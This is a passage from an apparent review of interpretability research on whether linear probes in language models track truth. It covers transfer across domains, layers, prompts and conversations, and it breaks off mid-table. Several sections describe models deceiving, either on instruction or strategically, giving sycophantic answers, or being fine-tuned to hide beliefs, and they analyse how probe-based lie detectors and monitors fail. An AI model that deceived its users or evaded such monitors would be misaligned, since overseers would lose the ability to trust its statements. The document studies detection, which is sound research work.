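Even a real loss of separation would be weak evidence about whether the model believes the fact, because the model may not have understood the altered sentence. A person who can't read a smudged sentence may still believe what it says. It would be more worrying if the model understood the altered sentence and reversed its judgment, but an AUROC for each kind of text doesn't show whether the judgment of any individual claim was reversed.

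### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, try to explain why probes transfer in some cases and fail in others. They propose that a model contains some truth directions that work across domains, some that work in only one, and many in between. A probe trained on one domain would pick up a mixture of these directions, and how well it transfers would depend on the mixture.

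Their main dataset, FLEED, covers five kinds of truth: fictional (Frodo carried the ring), logical, empirical, ethical and definitional (a triangle has three sides). They added two datasets meant to capture lying:

- **Sycophantic answers.** Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct first answered a multiple-choice question on science or mathematics. It then saw the question again with a message from a supposed expert who preferred some answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted this as a lie. In the honest comparison case, the expert preferred the answer the model had already given.
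- **Expectation-inverted answers.** The prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, followed by a true or false statement. Here a false statement did what the user asked, so they counted it as honest and a true statement as a lie.

They trained logistic regression probes on activations from layer 33, averaged over the tokens of the model's reply. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from its own domain. Elsewhere the results were:

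| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Any one of the five kinds of truth | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted answers | about 0.55 |
| Sycophantic answers | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted answers | The five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |
| All domains together | Each domain | about as high as the best single-domain probe |

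The other pairs among the five kinds of truth also transferred well. It may have helped that Ying and colleagues picked the layer that gave the best transfer among these five datasets, since *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that transfer can vary a lot between layers that look equally good on the training task. The wording of the false statements may also have helped. A language model produced most of them by altering true ones, often by adding "not", so that word was a clue to falsehood in four of the five datasets. This clue can't explain transfer to the ethical examples, where the reply was "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong" and the right choice depended on the action described. A floor of the kind Garg recommends, computed from wording alone, would show how much the clue contributed elsewhere.

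The expectation-inverted test reverses the labels, so a probe that perfectly tracked whether statements were factually true would have an AUROC of 0, and one that perfectly tracked what the user had asked for would have an AUROC of 1. The probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither reliably. In the other direction, the AUROC of 0.28 becomes 0.72 if we reverse the probe's scores, which means the probe carried a fair amount of information about factual truth.

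We would expect near-chance transfer to the sycophantic answers if the expert had persuaded the model. The model would then treat both its new answer and the unchanged answer in the comparison case as true, and a working truth probe would score both high. If the model instead gave in while still treating the new answer as false, the probe should have scored that answer low, unless the model encoded the answer's falsity in a way the probe couldn't read.

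The high score of the probe trained on sycophantic answers also does not show that the model represents its own dishonesty. The expert disagreed with the model's first answer in every "lie" and agreed with it in every honest case, so a probe could separate the two by detecting this disagreement.

### Why the plain cosine misleads

Ying and colleagues found that the plain cosine was near zero for most pairs of domains, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. Their explanation is that activations in Llama-3.3-70B have 8,192 numbers but vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions. Activations barely change along the other directions, so a probe's weights there have almost no effect on its scores, but the plain cosine still counts those weights fully.

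They replaced it with a cosine weighted by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B)

Take two probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5). Their plain cosine is (1 − 25)/26 = −0.92, so they look almost opposite. Suppose the first number in the activations has a variance of 4, the second has a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated. The weighted cosine is then (4 − 0.25)/(4 + 0.25) = 0.88. The probes differ only in the sign of the second weight, and the second number varies so little that they rank most examples in nearly the same order.

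Across pairs of domains, the weighted cosine predicted transfer AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the plain cosine. In simulations, the R² stayed above 0.95 for the weighted cosine but fell as low as 0.01 for the plain one.

This result is less surprising than it looks, because the weighted cosine equals the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One probe was trained on the test domain and ranks its examples almost perfectly, so another probe whose scores correlate closely with it will usually rank them well too. The measure also needs labels from the test domain to train the first probe, so it can't predict transfer to an unlabelled domain.

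Small plain cosines, including those reported by Azizian and Armstrong, are weak evidence for separate truth directions. This doesn't affect Azizian's finding that probes failed on unseen tasks, because those tests measured transfer directly.

### Does a joint fit reveal a general direction?

Ying and colleagues mainly argue that a probe can fail to transfer even when a general direction exists, because training on one domain doesn't isolate that direction. This is right as a point of logic, and the failures on negated statements are a clear example.

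They go further and take the success of joint fitting as confirmation that general directions exist. This doesn't follow so easily. Suppose activations have three numbers, and that truth shifts only the first in statements about history, only the second in chemistry and only the third in law:

| | True | False | Score with w = (1, 0, 0) | Score with w = (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | (2, 0, 0) | (−2, 0, 0) | 2, −2 | 2, −2 |
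| Chemistry | (0, 2, 0) | (0, −2, 0) | 0, 0 | 2, −2 |
| Law | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, −2) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The history probe, (1, 0, 0), fails on chemistry. Fitting one probe to both history and chemistry gives (1, 1, 0), which works perfectly on both, although this model has no truth feature that the two subjects share. This joint probe is the sum of two subject-specific directions, so it fails on law. If truth also shifted a fourth number in every subject, a joint probe would use that number too and would do better than chance on law.

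We can tell these cases apart only by testing on a domain left out of training. The joint probe of Ying and colleagues was trained on labelled examples of both sycophantic and expectation-inverted answers, so its success on them doesn't show transfer to a new domain. They warn that new types of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector.

Other studies did keep some tasks or topics out of training, with mixed results. Azizian's probes did poorly on an unseen task, and training on all seven tasks worked about as well as adding up separate probes, as in the three-number example. Liu's probes reached about 70% on unseen tasks after training on many more datasets, which suggests that some shared feature exists but is fairly weak. Bürger and colleagues got about 94% on unseen topics, but they used only short factual sentences. Within the five kinds of truth, Ying's single-domain probes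 are also good evidence for a shared direction, since each worked on kinds it hadn't been trained on. Task difficulty also affects these comparisons.

Another problem with calling the joint direction a truth direction is that it has to score true statements above false ones in ordinary text, but false ones above true ones after the instruction to play a dishonest person. No single direction could do both if the model encoded factual truth in the same way in the two contexts. The joint direction tracks something closer to whether a reply fits what the prompt calls for, which may be useful for monitoring but isn't the same as whether the model takes a claim to be true.

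### Removing directions one at a time

To show that general and specific directions coexist, Ying and colleagues removed directions from the activations and checked what other probes could still find. Removing a direction w from an activation h means subtracting the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (w·h / |w|²) w

For h = (4, 1) and w = (3, 1), this gives (0.1, −0.3), whose score along w is 3 × 0.1 − 0.3 = 0. After this step, every activation has the same score along w, so a new probe has to use other differences between activations.

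They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until they had five general directions at right angles to each other. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a test of whether a model lies about insider trading. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains and trained probes on one domain at a time. These probes were still accurate in their own domain but close to chance in nearly all others.

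So some information about the labels is useful in only one domain, but it is less clear whether this is information about truth. After the procedure removes everything the domains share, the remaining information could reflect a quirk of how a language model wrote the false statements for that dataset. Testing on held-out examples from the same dataset wouldn't reveal this, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their generated data may contain such quirks.

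A second method, LEACE, removes everything a linear probe could use to classify one chosen kind of truth. Probes retrained on the other kinds still classified their own domains perfectly, but now transferred to some domains and failed on others. The failures depended on which kind of truth LEACE had removed. This pattern fits several directions, each shared by several domains, better than one general direction or a separate direction for each domain.

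### Base models and chat models

Training a model to be an assistant seems to change how well probes transfer between kinds of truth. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with the base models they came from, using probes trained on the fictional, logical, empirical and definitional statements. On sycophantic answers, the AUROC was 0.74 for the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 respectively for the chat versions. For two Qwen models, the gap appeared only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily, so the result depends partly on how the probe is built.

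They suggest that this shift might explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The experiment shows only that the two changes occur together. That result would also fit a simpler explanation, that chat models defer more readily to a user's claimed expertise and change their verdict, so a factual probe has no falsehood to detect.

### Steering along general and specific directions

If the model relies on a truth direction, shifting activations along it should change the model's answers. Ying and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured how much shifting the activations at layer 15 changed the difference in log probability between the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name.

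Specific directions increased the difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction reduced it by 0.07. These effects are small, since an increase of 0.05 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 1.05 and a decrease of 0.07 multiplies it by about 0.93. The effects were largest where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, so the specific directions mostly reinforced correct answers and did little to fix wrong ones. The specific directions mainly made the wrong answer less likely, whereas the general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

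Ying and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the general direction is only a sum of specific ones, and that the model's later computation uses the specific ones. If so, this would be the three-number example in a real model. But they fitted the general direction partly to sycophantic answers and tested it on plain factual questions. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. A direction fitted to many kinds of factual statement, without sycophantic answers, might have helped, since Marks and Tegmark's purely factual directions did shift a model's answers.

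## How layer, instructions and conversation format affect transfer

A probe can also fail when the claim stays the same but the researcher reads a different layer, adds a question to the prompt, or continues the conversation for a few more turns. These changes give the model no new information about whether the claim is true, so a failure here might seem like especially good evidence against a stable belief.

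### Nine tasks at every layer

Most of the studies so far looked at one layer per model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi instead trained a logistic regression probe at every layer, reading the last token. They did this for nine tasks and four instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has 32 layers. The examples below are invented, but they follow the format of each task:

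| Task | Example of a true statement | Where truth becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Rome is in Italy. | Early to middle layers |
| One negated fact | The city of Rome is not in Peru. | Early to middle layers |
| Two facts joined by "and" | Rome is in Italy and Lima is in Peru. | Early to middle layers |
| Counting, two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Italy: Rome, Milan. | Early to middle layers |
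| Counting, five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Italy: Rome, Oslo, Milan, Lima, Cairo. | Late layers |
| Double counting, six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Italy and 1 is in Spain: Rome, Milan, Madrid, Oslo, Lima, Cairo. | Late layers |
| One arithmetic operation | 12 + 30 = 42 | Late layers |
| Two operations | (12 + 30) − 5 = 37 | Late layers |
| Three operations | (12 + 30)/(9 − 2) = 6 | Late layers |

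The two-city counting task behaves like the simpler ones, probably because the model can check that both cities are in the country without counting. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), probes were most accurate in the middle layers across several models and datasets. Those layers are a sensible place to probe for simple facts, but the model may not have computed a sum by then.

### Reading too early

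In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe trained on single affirmative facts is almost perfect on its own task from layer 4 onwards. Between layers 4 and 10, however, its AUROC on negated facts is close to 0, meaning that it scores false negated statements above true ones almost every time. In the middle layers, it ranks both affirmative and negated facts correctly.

Poulis and colleagues traced this change using Bürger's general truth direction, t_G, and polarity-sensitive direction, t_P. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 t_G accounted for more than t_P. These shares fit Bürger's equation, which predicts that the probe inverts until t_G overtakes t_P. The tie at layer 12 may explain why Bürger and colleagues, who used activations from that layer in a closely related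 model, found that the probe performed at about chance on negated statements instead of inverting.

So the inversion shows only that the model takes several layers to combine a claim with the "not". It doesn't show that the model's finished judgement is inconsistent.

A probe can score well on its training task even when the layer it reads is too early. A negated statement about a city's location is true when the city and country don't belong together. A probe trained only on such statements can therefore succeed by detecting whether the two are associated and reversing the answer, even in a layer where the model has barely processed the "not".

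### When the model may not have an answer

Harder tasks cause a different kind of failure. At layer 25, a probe trained on counting two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on counting five, while a probe trained on the five-city task reached 0.82. Probes trained on one arithmetic operation did much worse on two operations and worse still on three. Even probes trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

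Poulis and colleagues argue that the model's limited ability can't explain the counting failure, because a probe can read truth in the five-city task. But an AUROC of 0.82 means that even the probe trained on that task ranks 18% of true-false pairs the wrong way round. The paper also doesn't compare the probes with the model's own answers, so we don't know how often the model had worked out the count by the last token. The model may not have worked out the arithmetic results either. The false ones differ from the correct ones by at most 10, so a rough estimate often isn't enough to catch them, and the model has to finish the calculation without writing anything down.

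The truth signal is also much weaker in these tasks. At layer 25, the probe's direction captured 17% of the variation in activations for single facts, 1.1% for counting five cities and 0.5% for three operations. The drop in counting was already present with three cities and grew little with longer lists, so it seems to come mostly from having to count rather than from the list's length. The difficulty with harder factual tasks appeared in all four models.

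Someone who glances at a long sum without working it out has no opinion about whether the answer is right. If the model hasn't worked out the sum either, it has no belief about the answer, so the probe's failure is not evidence that the model's beliefs are unstable.

### Asking whether the statement is correct

Poulis and colleagues next compared a bare statement with the same statement placed between the question "Is the following correct?" and the cue "Answer:". They read the model's activations at the full stop in the first prompt and at the colon after "Answer" in the second. For single facts, negations and conjunctions, the truth directions from the two prompts were almost at right angles to each other.

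Probes can transfer well even when their plain cosines are near zero, so this result is less serious than it sounds. The probes trained on bare single facts and negations did much worse on the statements with the question only in particular layers. The counting probes did badly throughout, and the arithmetic probes got only somewhat worse.

Control experiments suggest that the directions shift only when the text reaches a point where the model is about to reply. Removing the word "Answer" but keeping the question brought the directions back close to those from the bare statements, which suggests that the question didn't cause the shift. Ending the prompt with "Answer." instead of "Answer:" made little difference, so the colon wasn't responsible either. A meaningless opening phrase followed by "Answer:" also shifted the directions, though less than the question and "Answer:" did together.

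At that point, different kinds of truth also looked more alike. Probes trained on one arithmetic operation already transferred well from bare statements to simple facts, with an average AUROC of 0.96, and this rose to 1.0 with the question. Probes trained on two operations transferred weakly without the question but reached an AUROC of 0.96 with it. In the Gemma models, mainly the probes trained on counting improved.

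One explanation is that the model represents its judgements about sums and cities in a common form when it has to give a verdict. Another is that the probes detect the upcoming "yes" or "no". The directions were similar whether the prompt asked for a yes–no or a true–false answer, so they can't depend on one particular word, but they could still represent a positive answer in general. If so, the probe would be a good guide to what the model is about to say, which is useful evidence about causal use, but we would learn little more from it than from asking the model.

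### From instructed dishonesty to realistic deception

The strongest reported case of transfer comes from a probe for deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's activations on the same scientific facts under instructions to be either honest or dishonest, then trained a logistic regression probe to tell the two conditions apart. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), they tested this probe where the model deceived without being told to, for example about insider trading.

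They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. But in *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this performance only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe averages its scores over all the tokens in a reply, so the threshold should be set to flag 1% of harmless replies. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the harmless replies and set the threshold to flag 1% of those tokens.

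Suppose 98 of 100 harmless replies have 500 tokens each and low scores, while the other two have five tokens each and high scores. The short replies contain only 10 of the 49,010 tokens, so both can exceed a threshold that flags 1% of tokens. But they make up 2% of the replies, twice the intended false-alarm rate. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of replies instead, the share of deceptive replies caught in a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

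The probe still worked fairly well on other prompted lies, with a median balanced accuracy of 0.84 on a varied set across 31 models. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe did much worse on models that Cooney and colleagues had fine-tuned to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. Median AUROC fell from 0.91 on prompted lies to 0.75 on these models, and balanced accuracy from 0.85 to 0.52. Much of this failure comes from the threshold for calling a reply a lie, but the lower AUROC shows that the probe also got worse at ranking lies above honest replies.

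A probe can rank examples very well and still miss most deception if false alarms have to be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of AI agents under pressure, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification. The probe detected 56.8% of the positive cases when false alarms were limited to 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the limit was 1%. It used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed transcripts of another model, Gemini, so it can't have read Gemini's beliefs and must have relied on how GLM processed them.

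It is also unclear what a probe trained on contrasting instructions learns. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that the training label in such a design is "the instruction was deceptive". If both instructions are equally common and the model lies at rate d_h under the honest one and d_d under the deceptive one, this label agrees with "the model lied" at a rate of

½[(1 − d_h) + d_d]

With d_h = 0.1 and d_d = 0.9, the two labels agree 90% of the time, so a probe can score well as a lie detector while detecting only the instruction. A control experiment used inserted replies that didn't state the value the model might have lied about. Probes could still identify the preceding instruction.

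Insider trading scenarios test for this because they contain no instruction to deceive. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) provides a sharper test, using false answers from models playing characters such as a flat-earther and true answers from the same models as ordinary assistants. In Llama 3.3 70B, the probe trained on contrasting instructions had an AUROC of 0.862 when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, but 0.438 when both kinds of answer followed the character's prompt. A second probe from Goldowsky-Dill, trained on short stories in which a character had a reason to lie or tell the truth, fell only from 0.941 to 0.819.

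The paper's usual method for choosing a layer takes the earliest one with the best score on held-out training data. For the contrasting-instructions probe this was layer 4, where the probe scored only 0.645 on the answers with their original prompts. The AUROC of 0.862 comes from layer 22, which was chosen for its performance on a separate set of deceptive role-play. This supports the same suspicion, since an early layer can be excellent for recognising an instruction but of little use for recognising a false answer.

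The transfer to realistic deception is still impressive, and it suggests that instructed and spontaneous dishonesty share a feature inside the model. But that feature could track whether a reply is what an assistant ought to give, which wouldn't require a stable internal representation of whether each claim is true.

### When the lie comes earlier in the conversation

Goldowsky-Dill's probe averages over a reply, but many truth probes read only the last token of the whole text. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025), Ichmoukhamedov and Martens tested what happens when that token is some distance from the false statement. They turned each of 5,202 true and false statements on six topics, affirmative and negated, into conversations in which an assistant tells a truth or a falsehood.

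There were three basic formats, all short and all ending with the assistant's true or false statement. The researchers made four versions of each:

- the short conversation alone
- the short conversation followed by unrelated small talk
- the short conversation followed by a fixed closing phrase that asks the model to consider whether the conversation contains a lie
- the short conversation followed by the small talk and then the closing phrase

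The experiment used 12 datasets. Linear probes were trained on activations from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct and tested on topics left out of the training data. The mean activation of each topic within each format was subtracted, so a shifted threshold can't explain the results.

Probes trained on plain statements transferred well to conversations that ended with the lie, but very poorly to those where small talk followed it. Training on short conversations instead of plain statements didn't help. Adding the closing phrase to both the short and the long conversations greatly improved transfer between them, but slightly worsened transfer among the short formats.

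Ichmoukhamedov and Martens suggest that small talk draws the last token's attention away from the lie and that the closing phrase brings it back. Part of the benefit came from giving every conversation the same ending. A control instruction to count letters also improved transfer, though by less than the phrase about lies.

### Why the token matters

The last token's activation can draw on all the earlier tokens, but it may not contain all their information. The model computes this activation mainly to help predict what follows. If a remark about Paris is followed by small talk about the weekend, knowing whether the remark is true may not help with that prediction.

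This failure can't show that the small talk changed how the model processed the false statement, because later tokens can't change the activations of earlier ones. If a short conversation and a longer one are identical through the end of the false statement, their activations at that point are also identical, whatever follows. A probe that read that token would give the same score in both. The failure shows only that the probe couldn't detect the result of that processing at a later token.

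Moving a probe by even a token or so can greatly change how well it performs. Von Klinski and colleagues trained probes on facts about cities and Spanish words, then tested them on answers from Llama 3.3 70B, each with its original prompt. Reading the marker that ends the assistant's turn, instead of the last token of the statement, raised the AUROC from 0.628 to 0.900. The marker has almost no meaning of its own and comes after the statement is complete, so the model may use it to sum up the reply.

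The end-of-turn marker isn't a reliable place to read in every model. In Gemma 3 27B, the probe on the statement's last token scored 0.840, while a version that read the end-of-turn marker and also used chat formatting in training scored 0.735. Reading from the marker didn't remove the influence of instructions either. On a test where the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer followed it, the Llama probe on the end-of-turn marker had an AUROC of 0.164.

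Averaging over tokens avoids having to pick a single one. Ying and colleagues chose it after comparing how well it and other options transferred between their datasets. But an average can hide a brief signal. If a probe scores 10 on one token of a reply and 0 on the other 99, the reply's average score is only 0.1.

### Does this count against a standing belief?

People don't keep all their beliefs in mind at once. Someone chatting about the weather still believes that the pharmacy shuts at six. A language model's weights stay the same across conversations, but it computes new activations for each text. If a model has standing beliefs, the weights are the obvious place for them, and we shouldn't expect every belief to appear in the activations of every token.

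There is also some theoretical reason to expect a truth signal mainly where it is useful. In the toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues, the truth direction adjusts how confident the model is about the next fact, depending on whether the previous one was true. If larger models work similarly, keeping a truth signal available would be of little use after the conversation has moved to an unrelated topic.

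One objection is that this defence makes standing beliefs too easy to attribute. A closing question may lead the model to form a judgement on the spot, just as someone who has never thought about 12 + 30 can immediately work out that it is 42. The letter-counting phrase is partial evidence against this objection. It improved transfer without asking about truth, so some information about the lie must have reached the last token anyway.

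Asking the model about its answer can also affect transfer. One of the probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?". In Gemma 4 31B, it separated true from false answers perfectly when each followed its original prompt. When both followed the character's prompt, its AUROC fell to 0.171, meaning it usually ranked true and false answers in the wrong order. Perhaps the model answered the question in character and treated the true statement as the lie, in which case the probe picked up the character's judgment instead of the assistant's.

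How much a failed probe counts against a belief therefore depends on in which contexts we require the belief to be active. Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's default belief as what it consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. A model could have a default belief that the Earth is round even if its activations showed no trace of that belief while it played a flat-earther. Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if the model knows it is false in the context where it makes it. If even a good probe could find no such knowledge during the role-play, that would be evidence that the flat-earther's answer wasn't a lie, but the model could still have the default belief.

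## How earlier text changes what a probe reads as true

Text before the token a probe reads may be evidence about whether a statement is true, or it may be irrelevant, like small talk inserted after the statement. Someone who believes that a pharmacy shuts at six should change their mind on reading a notice that it shuts at five this week, and doing so wouldn't make their beliefs unstable. So a changed probe score counts against a stable belief only if the earlier text gave no good reason to judge the statement differently.

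### Premises that should matter and premises that shouldn't

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of change in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. Their prompts give a premise and then a hypothesis, and label each as correct or incorrect. One dataset describes pictures. The premise might be that four children are playing in water, and the hypothesis that the children are wet. The model can't see the picture, so the premise is its only evidence. In the other dataset, EntailmentBank, the premises are scientific facts and the hypothesis is an answer to a school science question, which the model may be able to judge without the premises.

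They call the change that an affirmed premise makes to the probe's output the premise effect:

PE = p(hypothesis after the affirmed premise) − p(hypothesis alone)

They then calculate an error by dividing the size of each unwanted change in the probe's output by the premise effect, which is the change a relevant premise causes. Suppose a probe gives "The children are wet" 0.5 on its own and 0.8 after the premise about water, so the premise effect is 0.3. If replacing the premise with a string of random characters moves the output from 0.5 to 0.65, the error is 0.15/0.3 = 0.5. If an unrelated premise moves it from 0.5 to 0.44, the error is 0.06/0.3 = 0.2. A rational believer would have an error of 0 in both cases.

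These are the results for logistic regression probes on Llama2-7b and EntailmentBank, each at its most accurate layer:

| | Trained without premises | Trained with premises |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, premises affirmed | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Right answers, premises denied | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| All answers, no premises | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wrong answers, premises denied | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Wrong answers, premises affirmed | 0.24 | 0.10 |
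| Error from random characters | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| Error from unrelated premises | 0.90 | 0.58 |

On average, relevant premises raise the scores of right answers and lower those of wrong ones, as they should, even for a probe trained without premises. In the last two rows, though, random characters changed that probe's output about as much as real premises did.

The error scores ignore the direction of a change, so nonsense may have raised some claims' scores and lowered others', leaving the averages sensible even though individual scores changed a lot. The probe isn't the only source of error, since the model's own probabilities for the words "correct" and "incorrect" had errors of 0.96 and 0.90. But training with premises roughly halved the errors, so the activations also contain a direction that nonsense disturbs less.

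A model could reasonably respond to a denied premise in two ways. It could accept the denial, in which case the premise should no longer support the hypothesis, or it could rely on its own evaluation of the premise, in which case the denial should make no difference. The probe results were closer to the first pattern. In the later layers of another model, OLMo-7B, the instruction-tuned version followed that pattern more closely than the base version did. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true even when they conflict with its own evaluation.

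If a model first retrieved a stored judgment of a hypothesis and only later took the premises into account, a probe at some layer should be able to tell right answers from wrong ones without being affected by the premises. The researchers found no sign of such a layer.

They also tested whether the model uses the direction a probe finds. In Llama2-13b, they moved the activations of affirmed premises towards "false" along that direction, then applied the same probe to the hypothesis. The probe assigned lower probabilities to hypotheses that followed from the premises and higher probabilities to those that contradicted them, as expected if the model's later computation relies on where the premise lies along that direction. The largest change was about ten percentage points. In the smaller model, affirming the premises raised the share of right answers by 28 to 42 points, so the direction probably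 carries only part of a premise's influence.

### Passages that agree or conflict with what a model remembers

A premise can also contradict something the model learned in training. *How Context Shapes Truth* compares activations with and without a passage in four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The study tells each model to answer "Yes" or "No" to a statement and records the activation just before the answer. Subtracting the activation for the false answer from the activation for the true one gives a "truth vector" for that statement. The study then measures the angle between the vectors with and without the passage, as well as their relative length. A relative length above 1 means the passage moved the two activations further apart.

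In the early layers, the two vectors were close to right angles. The angle dropped sharply towards the middle layers, then either levelled off or rose again. It rose again for passages that conflicted with the model's presumed knowledge, in every model but the smallest. The table gives results for the final layer. The angles are relative to the effect of a mismatched passage, taken from another statement in the same dataset:

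| | Extra angle, conflicting | Extra angle, agreeing | Relative length, conflicting | Relative length, agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0° | −10.3° | 1.20 | 1.34 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 12.5° | 0.1° | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.8° | −9.1° | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 2.0° | −1.8° | 1.26 | 1.16 |

In the two larger models, a conflicting passage rotated the vector more than an irrelevant one did. In Llama and Qwen, an agreeing passage rotated it less than an irrelevant one did. This is odd if the angle measures how much the model's beliefs changed, because irrelevant text should change them least.

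A bigger problem is that the angle doesn't depend on which statements are true. Write a_Y and a_N for the activations before "Yes" and "No", and let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The truth vector is then

v = τ·(a_Y − a_N)

The same τ multiplies the vectors with and without the passage, so it cancels out of the cosine of the angle between them (τ·τ is always 1). It doesn't affect their lengths either. Replacing every truth label in the dataset with a coin flip would therefore leave all the angles and relative lengths unchanged. So the study measures how a passage changes the difference between being about to answer "Yes" and being about to answer "No" to a statement. That may well reflect how the model handles conflicting information, but it can't show that a direction for truth turned.

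It is also somewhat uncertain whether the "conflicting" passages contradict what the models know. The "agreeing" and "conflicting" passages come from a dataset built around larger models, and the study notes that the models it tested may lack the knowledge in question. The study also had to drop every statement on which a model didn't follow all the instructions. With a passage present, Llama followed them all for only 51% of the statements in the conflicting set and 41% in the agreeing set.

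### Instructions to deceive

An instruction to lie gives a model no evidence about the statement that follows, so it shouldn't affect whether the model believes that statement. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) had models label statements "True" or "False" under a neutral prompt, a prompt to be honest, or a prompt to be deceptive and answer incorrectly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled 97% of simple affirmative statements correctly under the neutral prompt and 10% under the deceptive one. Some models barely followed the deceptive prompt, such as Mistral-7B, which still got 92% right.

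The researchers trained a separate probe for each prompt to predict the label that the instruction called for. In Llama, the best accuracy of TTPD, the two-direction method of Bürger and colleagues, was 84% under the honest prompt, 86% under the neutral one and 80% under the deceptive one. The deceptive prompt always calls for the opposite of the correct label, so reversing the probe's predictions recovers the truth with the same accuracy. Probes could therefore recover the truth nearly as well when the model was instructed to lie as under the other two prompts.

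Long and colleagues suggest that the model preserves the factual signal until its later layers, which then switch the answer. They may be right, but training separate probes for the honest and deceptive prompts can't establish this, because each probe can learn a different direction. They would have to train a probe on the honest prompt and test it, unchanged, under the deceptive prompt.

Their other main measurement has a similar gap. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, and compared the average features under each pair of prompts. The honest and neutral averages were nearly the same, while the deceptive average moved sharply away from them around layers 10 to 16 of Llama. But each average combines true and false statements. Suppose a feature has the value 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and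 the deceptive instruction swaps the two. With equal numbers of each, the average is 0.5 before and after, so this measurement would miss a complete reversal of the truth signal. The shift they found could be the model's representation of having been told to lie.

### Opposite day

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, applied the same probe before and after a change of instructions. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and trained logistic regression probes on basic yes-or-no questions about science and about the model itself, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They wrote each possible answer as the model's reply and read the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". This let them score both the right and the wrong answer to every question, regardless of which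 one the model would have given.

They summarise the result with a margin. For each question, they subtract the probe's score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one, then add up the differences. The vacuum question contributes 5 if "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2, and −3 if the scores later become −1 and 2. Raising all scores equally doesn't change the margin, so a negative margin means the probe generally ranks wrong answers above right ones.

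In their first prompt, they tell the model that today is opposite day and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the real answer. Two examples follow, including one where the model's answer is that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun. After the instruction alone, the probe separated right answers from wrong ones much less clearly. After the examples, it ranked wrong answers above right ones. A probe for ethical and unethical answers also reversed, as did both kinds of probe in Qwen3 14B.

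The probe may have inverted because it had learned to recognise answers that fit what the user wants, as Lampinen and colleagues suspected. They refitted it on questions asked with and without the opposite-day prompt, labelling answers by whether they were factually correct, and the new direction ranked right answers above wrong ones in both settings. Like the inversion on negated statements, the first probe's inversion is therefore no reason to think that the model lost track of the facts.

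### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

The refitted probe is the interesting one because the researchers had already removed the easiest way for it to go wrong. They tested it on two long conversations. In one, taken from earlier research, a user and a language model discuss whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma hadn't produced either conversation, but the researchers replayed the text as if it had, stopping at various points to ask questions.

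The margin stayed about the same on general questions, but in both cases it became negative on questions about the conversation's topic. The same happened when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation, with the user's messages kept as close as possible to the original.

The paper also gives the accuracy of the model's own answers:

| Questions about | No earlier text | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
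|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
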